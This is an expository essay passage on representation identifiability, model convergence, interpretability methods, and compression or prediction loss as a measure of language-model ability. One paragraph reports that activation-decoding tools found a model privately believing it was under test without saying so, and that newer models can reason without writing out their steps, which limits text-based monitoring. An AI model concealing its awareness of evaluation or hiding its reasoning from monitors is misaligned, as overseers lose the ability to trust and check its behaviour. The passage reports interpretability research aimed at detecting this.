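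Rudin's main examples involve supervised prediction from a modest number of variables that have a meaning, such as a person's age. A single pixel has no comparable meaning, and an image generator has to reproduce thousands of pixels together. Her argument shows that flexibility and inspection don't always conflict, but it doesn't give us a readable model of photographs.

### What equal predictions determine

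The claim that many internal arrangements give the same outputs also needs a qualification. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that for many networks, equal outputs almost fix the features in the last layer. These networks have the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y))/Z(x).

In a language model, x is the preceding text, f(x) is the last layer's feature vector, y is a possible next token and g(y) is a vector of weights for that token. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Comparing y with some fixed token y₀ removes it:

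log [p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)] = f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)].

Now suppose that a second network, with features f′ and token vectors g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Then

f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(x) · [g′(y) − g′(y₀)]

for every text and every token. If the feature vectors contain d numbers, choosing d different tokens gives d linear equations for f(x). As long as the tokens' difference vectors are linearly independent in both networks, we can solve these equations and get

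f(x) = A f′(x),

with the same matrix A for every text. A linear probe therefore works equally well on both networks.

This constrains the representations, but A can still mix all the coordinates, so the theorem doesn't give any single coordinate a meaning. It covers the last layer's features but doesn't determine the weights. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true factors behind the data. Linking them to those factors requires further assumptions about how the data arose.

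The theorem also requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two networks can have almost the same probabilities without having similar features. For example, suppose four inputs each have a different correct label. In one network, the features of inputs 1 to 4 point north, east, south and west. In the other, they point north, south, east and west. In both networks, each label's vector has length ρ and points in the same direction as its input's features.

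For ρ = 10, both networks give the correct label a probability of about 99.99%, and the KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.0005 nats. For ρ = 20, the divergence is about 0.00000004 nats. Yet inputs 1 and 3 have opposite features in the first network and perpendicular ones in the second. No linear map can turn opposite vectors into perpendicular ones, so the representations remain different however small the divergence becomes.

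Some guarantees do allow for small errors. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, separately trained models have nearly the same representation up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. Linear ICA can then remove the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined. The paper finds the same pattern in existing pretrained models. These results make it more reasonable to compare individual coordinates across models, but features that every training run reproduces may still not be the factors that generated the data.

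### Do large models converge?

If large networks all ended up with the same representation, it would matter less that other arrangements are possible. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. As vision models and language models grow, data points that are close together in one are increasingly close together in the other. One way to measure this is to find, for each captioned photograph, the most similar photographs in a vision model's representation and the most similar captions in a language model's, then count how many photograph-caption pairs appear in both lists.

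*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. The extent of convergence also depends on the measure. When *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected similarity scores for chance agreement, neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but the growth in centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of data points, largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction itself can remove this growth, because it adjusts the highest score over many layers. They consider it unresolved whether representations converge as a whole.

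CKA can also be high without learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared architecture. Training changes the weights, so we can't tell from these two numbers how much of the 0.612 comes from architecture. But because the untrained models scored higher, similarity alone is weak evidence of a shared model of reality.

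Even if two representations agreed on all distances, that would not determine the sources. In the diamond example, the mixing formulas preserve all distances, so (s₁, s₂) and (x₁, x₂) have a neighbour overlap of 100% and a CKA of 1, but only one of these representations separates the sources.

### Inspection after training

Many researchers accept that training won't produce a readable network, so they study the finished network by experiment. They change an internal quantity and observe the effect on the output. This gives evidence about the network's computation that a good fit can't provide.

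Gao and colleagues combined this approach with sparse weights. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In the sparse model, they found the quantity that represents the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model, that model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. Both experiments used small models with four layers, so it is unclear whether bridges would work for large ones.

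Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there mainly sought to explain a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable parts. That has proved difficult, whereas translating a model's internal activity into text has proved more tractable. The team now favours work that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

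*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one method for doing this. The method trains one copy of the language model under study to turn an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy to turn the description back into the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

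Like the other objectives, this one doesn't require the descriptions to be true. If one copy wrote "cat" wherever it should write "dog" and the other reversed the swap, the reconstruction would be just as good. Starting from a model that already uses words in their ordinary sense makes such a private code less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation when the context implied it.

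The researchers also used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers checked these findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading what a model writes may therefore reveal fewer problems, so developing monitors that inspect activations directly becomes more urgent.

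## The case that prediction serves every goal

Learning to predict text has produced the most capable AI systems, though it doesn't make a network readable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. On the strongest version of this view, a good enough predictor is both a density model and a sampler, and it can only get that good by learning useful features and finding the structure behind the data. Barak hoped that one encoder and one decoder could serve every purpose, and language modeling is a similar attempt with one loss.

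### What an exact density determines

Suppose we know p(x) exactly. We can then calculate the probability of any part b of a data point given another part a:

p(b|a) = p(a, b)/Σ_b′ p(a, b′).

Many tasks consist of predicting one part of the data from another. If a collection of film reviews includes star ratings, an exact model of the collection can predict the rating from the text, and no separately trained classifier could have a lower average log loss. The model can also generate samples one value at a time, as any autoregressive model does.

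These calculations may take too long to be practical. To find the exact probability of ten missing tokens given the text on both sides, we would have to sum over every way of filling the gap. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways.

### Why a short code needs regularities

A model can give an exact density without learning good features, so the case for features rests on code length. Suppose a text contains many products such as 347 × 29 = 10063. A compressor that treats the five digits of the answer as random needs 16.6 bits to store them, while one that can multiply needs none. If the instructions for multiplying take 2,000 bits, including them makes the total code shorter once the text has at least 121 products. The same applies to grammar, geography or the plot of a novel. Anything that makes the text more predictable can shorten the code, so the shortest code has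 to use it.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe an ideal version of this compressor, the Solomonoff predictor S. It averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program q of length ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). Since S(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x),

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

S needs at most ℓ(q) bits more than q, however much data there is. In the example, the number of extra bits would be at most the length of a predictor that can multiply, even over a billion products. But nobody can compute S, and the inequality doesn't show that a neural network comes close to S.

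Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, applied this idea to later tasks in his 2023 talk *An Observation on Generalization*. Let X be a large unlabelled collection and Y the data for a task, and let K be the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Compressing X and Y together instead of separately saves

K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y) bits.

This saving measures the structure that X and Y share. An ideal compressor would use everything in X that helps predict Y. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) cites the talk for using compression to explain why unsupervised learning works. The formula also shows that unsupervised learning doesn't help when X and Y share no structure. If X is a list of coin flips, the saving is zero however long the list is.

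### One network as density, sampler and feature extractor

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress the text. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it with each symbol. In an example by Delétang and colleagues, the first letter, A, has probability 0.45 and narrows the interval to [0, 0.45). The second, I, has probability 0.6 and narrows it to [0.09, 0.36). The width, 0.27, is the product of the two probabilities, and identifying an interval of this width takes about −log₂ 0.27, or 1.9 bits.

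With this method, Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common compression program gzip. Chinchilla had learned almost entirely from text, but it also compressed patches of photographs to 48.0%, compared with 58.5% for the specialised image format PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the specialised audio format FLAC. Chinchilla's photograph and speech figures come from the paper's detailed results; its abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%. But a model that compresses one kind of data well may compress another badly. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% but more than doubled the size of the photographs.

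These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed text together are 140 times the size of the original text. This weakens the claim that a large network is a short description of its data. Delétang and colleagues mention an alternative, prequential coding, in which the receiver gets the training script instead of the parameters and trains the same network while decoding. The code then consists of the script and the bits needed to encode the text using the network's predictions as it learns. This suits large networks much better, though it takes a lot of computation.

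To sample from a language model, we draw one token at a time. Delétang and colleagues showed that any compressor can generate data in a similar way. If adding "a" to a file lengthens the compressed version by 1 bit and adding "b" lengthens it by 3, then "a" should be four times as likely. They had gzip and Chinchilla complete photographs whose right half was missing. Chinchilla's completions were much less noisy than gzip's, but both sets were incoherent. They point out that good compression comes with "no strong guarantee" of good samples, because each generated value is used to predict the next and small errors accumulate.

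The same network also provides features, since a linear classifier can use the activations of any layer. Sutskever's main example was image GPT, a transformer that OpenAI had trained to predict pixels one at a time. As its prediction loss fell, linear classifiers trained on its features became more accurate.

### Loss as a guide to ability

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested the link between compression and ability on 31 language models from different organisations. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, and compared this with the model's scores on 12 benchmarks. They used only base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further.

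Among the general-purpose models, the correlation between average score and bits per character was −0.93. A straight line predicted the average scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. The relationship held across models with different architectures, training data and ways of dividing text into tokens.

The correlation depended on the text. For mathematics benchmarks, it was −0.95 with mathematics papers but only −0.62 with web pages. When models had to solve mathematics problems by writing programs, it was −0.93 with a mixture of code and mathematics papers, compared with −0.73 for code alone and −0.79 for mathematics papers alone. These results support the compression argument, which implies that a model's loss on a text reflects an ability only if that ability helps to predict the text. But they also mean that no single loss measures general ability.

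Larger training budgets tend to improve both loss and benchmark scores, so the correlation alone doesn't show that a lower loss causes greater ability. Du et al. (2024) made a more controlled comparison of models that shared a corpus, tokenisation and architecture but differed in size and amount of training data. Models with the same loss performed equally well. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, so a steady fall in loss can bring a sudden gain in ability.

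In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, measured as log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still tracks perceived real-world performance. The table follows Yang Liang's (2026) account on the Chinese news site DoNews. The middle column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the actual next tokens.

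| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |

A fluent chatbot and a system that solves open mathematical problems differ by only ten percentage points. We would expect this small gap if most tokens are easy to predict and the rest require increasingly difficult reasoning. However, people matched the abilities to the losses only after the fact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

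The AI evaluation organisation METR analysed the same data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The earlier, slower period is harder to explain with the compression argument. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which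 rewards a model for successful answers.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) estimated how much ability depends on each stage. He used the base model's loss and the release date to predict how 19 reasoning models with public weights scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The two together explained 90% of the variation in scores. At the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points per year, about half the 13.3 points per year gained by the best open models. The results were similar whether he measured the loss on code or on web pages.

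A low loss isn't strictly necessary for ability either. Ivanov notes that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

### Equal loss with unequal transfer

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that two models with the same loss can differ in how good their features are, so a low loss doesn't guarantee good features. They generated artificial text from known random processes, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss and train models almost to that level. The models learned to predict hidden tokens from the surrounding text, and were then tested on tasks that included identifying hidden variables of the process that generated the text.

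Models with the same near-optimal loss performed differently on these tasks. Accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss stopped falling. Larger models beat smaller ones with the same loss. Liu and colleagues also trained some models with an extra objective, chosen to damage later performance, that left the loss unchanged.

They compared the trained networks with a "look-up table", an imaginary model whose features are the correct probabilities of the hidden token. It has the lowest possible loss, but a linear probe did better on the features of an ordinary trained model than on those of the table. The diamond example shows how this can happen. A perfect predictor of x₂ from x₁ needs only |x₁|, because the interval of possible values is the same for x₁ and −x₁. A feature that keeps only |x₁| is useless for finding the sign of s₁, although x₁ itself gives the right sign three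 times out of four.

The useful features must therefore come partly from the training process. Liu and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss, those in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, transferred better. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and the loss is (ab − 1)². The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss, but the total curvature, 2(a² + b²), is 4 for the first and about 200 for the second, so the first is flatter. Liu and colleagues proved that random variation between training batches pushes a network towards flatter solutions and that, in a simplified language of matched brackets, the flattest solution has the most useful features.

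Du and colleagues' finding that equal loss brings equal performance seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' result, since both groups compared models of different sizes. The findings probably differ because the groups studied different conditions. Liu and colleagues worked near the lowest possible loss, where the loss can hardly fall any further, and they acknowledge that reaching this point with real text is currently too difficult. When the loss is well above that minimum, a model usually has to learn something new to lower it. Loss may therefore become a less reliable guide to features as models approach the entropy of text, and nobody knows how close they are.

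### What a limited learner can extract

The compression argument also assumes that a learner can find whatever regularities the data contain. Finzi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider only programs P that run within a given time limit and choose the one that minimises

ℓ(P) + average of −log₂ P(x).

The length of the best program, ℓ(P), is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure a learner with this time limit can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

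A pseudorandom generator can expand a 256-bit seed into a billion bits that no known efficient method can tell from coin flips. A learner with unlimited time could find the seed and predict every bit. A realistic learner predicts no better than chance however long it trains, so for that learner the data have almost no epiplexity and very high entropy. A single letter repeated a billion times has little of either. The loss is at its maximum for the pseudorandom bits and almost zero for the repeated letter, but the learner learns little from either file.

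Comparing losses on different data therefore doesn't show which model has learned more. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training curve by adding up how much the loss at each step exceeds the final loss. For example, if the loss averages half a bit per token above its final value over a billion tokens of training, the network has absorbed about 500 million bits of structure. They report that these estimates track performance on later tasks.

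Finzi and colleagues also argue that the order of the data matters for a learner with limited computation. Suppose each line of a text contains two random prime numbers of about 1,000 bits each and their product. If the primes come first, they take about 2,000 bits to encode, and the product needs no more because the learner can multiply. If the product comes first, it takes about 2,000 bits, and the first prime then takes about 1,000 more because nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers. An exact p(x) would give the same code length in both orders. A density does fix every conditional probability, but a model trained to predict in one direction may still be unable to predict in the other.

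### How later training changes the distribution

The language models that people use have usually gone through further training, often reinforcement learning. A common version of it rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from the pretrained distribution p₀. With reward r(x) and penalty strength β, the best distribution is

p_new(x) = p₀(x) e^(r(x)/β)/Z,

where Z is again the normalising constant. This is still a proper density, but no longer an estimate of the data distribution.

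Even a small difference in reward can greatly reduce variety. Suppose two good answers have pretrained probabilities of 60% and 40%, matching how often people give them. If the first answer's reward is 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, its odds increase by a factor of e², or 7.4, and its probability rises to 92%. The average log loss on people's answers rises from 0.67 to 1.05 nats.

Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in real models in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made outputs substantially less diverse than training on example answers alone, but it also helped the models generalise to new kinds of input.

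Calibration can also get worse. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained model's confidence on a multiple-choice test differed from its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, and by 7.4 points after later training. This loss is sometimes acceptable, since giving up some calibration can reduce false statements.

Huang and colleagues excluded such models from their study because the models are no longer general-purpose compressors of text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss measures only the raw model and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A developer can keep the base model for density estimation and release the modified one as an assistant. Both come from the same pretraining, but neither version is best for both goals.

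### Where scale helps

The compression argument needs no further support for density estimation, because the loss directly measures how well a model does it. For sampling, the argument holds in the limit, but it gives no useful guarantee for current models. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1 only if the model's expected loss is within 0.02 nats of the minimum, or 0.00002 nats per token for a text of 1,000 tokens. OpenAI's models have recently improved by 0.156 nats per token in a year, so the older ones missed this threshold by a factor of thousands. Scale narrows the gap between density estimation and sampling, and generated text has clearly improved, but the evidence for this has to come from examining the samples.

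In practice, models that predict better usually learn better representations, though there are known exceptions. This rule is more reliable when the training text is more varied, because predicting varied text requires more of the abilities that later tasks use. The exceptions also matter less at scale, because users can often give a large language model a task in words instead of training a classifier on its features.

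Structure discovery is different because an exact density of the diamond fits the true sources and the Darmois codes equally well. A larger network or more points from the same diamond can't show which is right. Near-perfect prediction can miss the mechanism in practice too, as it did with the transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law. A language model can state Newton's law, but only because its training text contains physics books. That is often good enough for someone who wants to know the law, but it doesn't help a scientist whose data come from a process nobody has described yet.

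More varied data can help that scientist. A predictor trained on recordings from enough different conditions could learn a density for each condition, and together these densities would determine the sources. Even then, the prediction loss wouldn't make the network represent the sources separately, so the scientist would still need a method such as nonlinear ICA to extract them.
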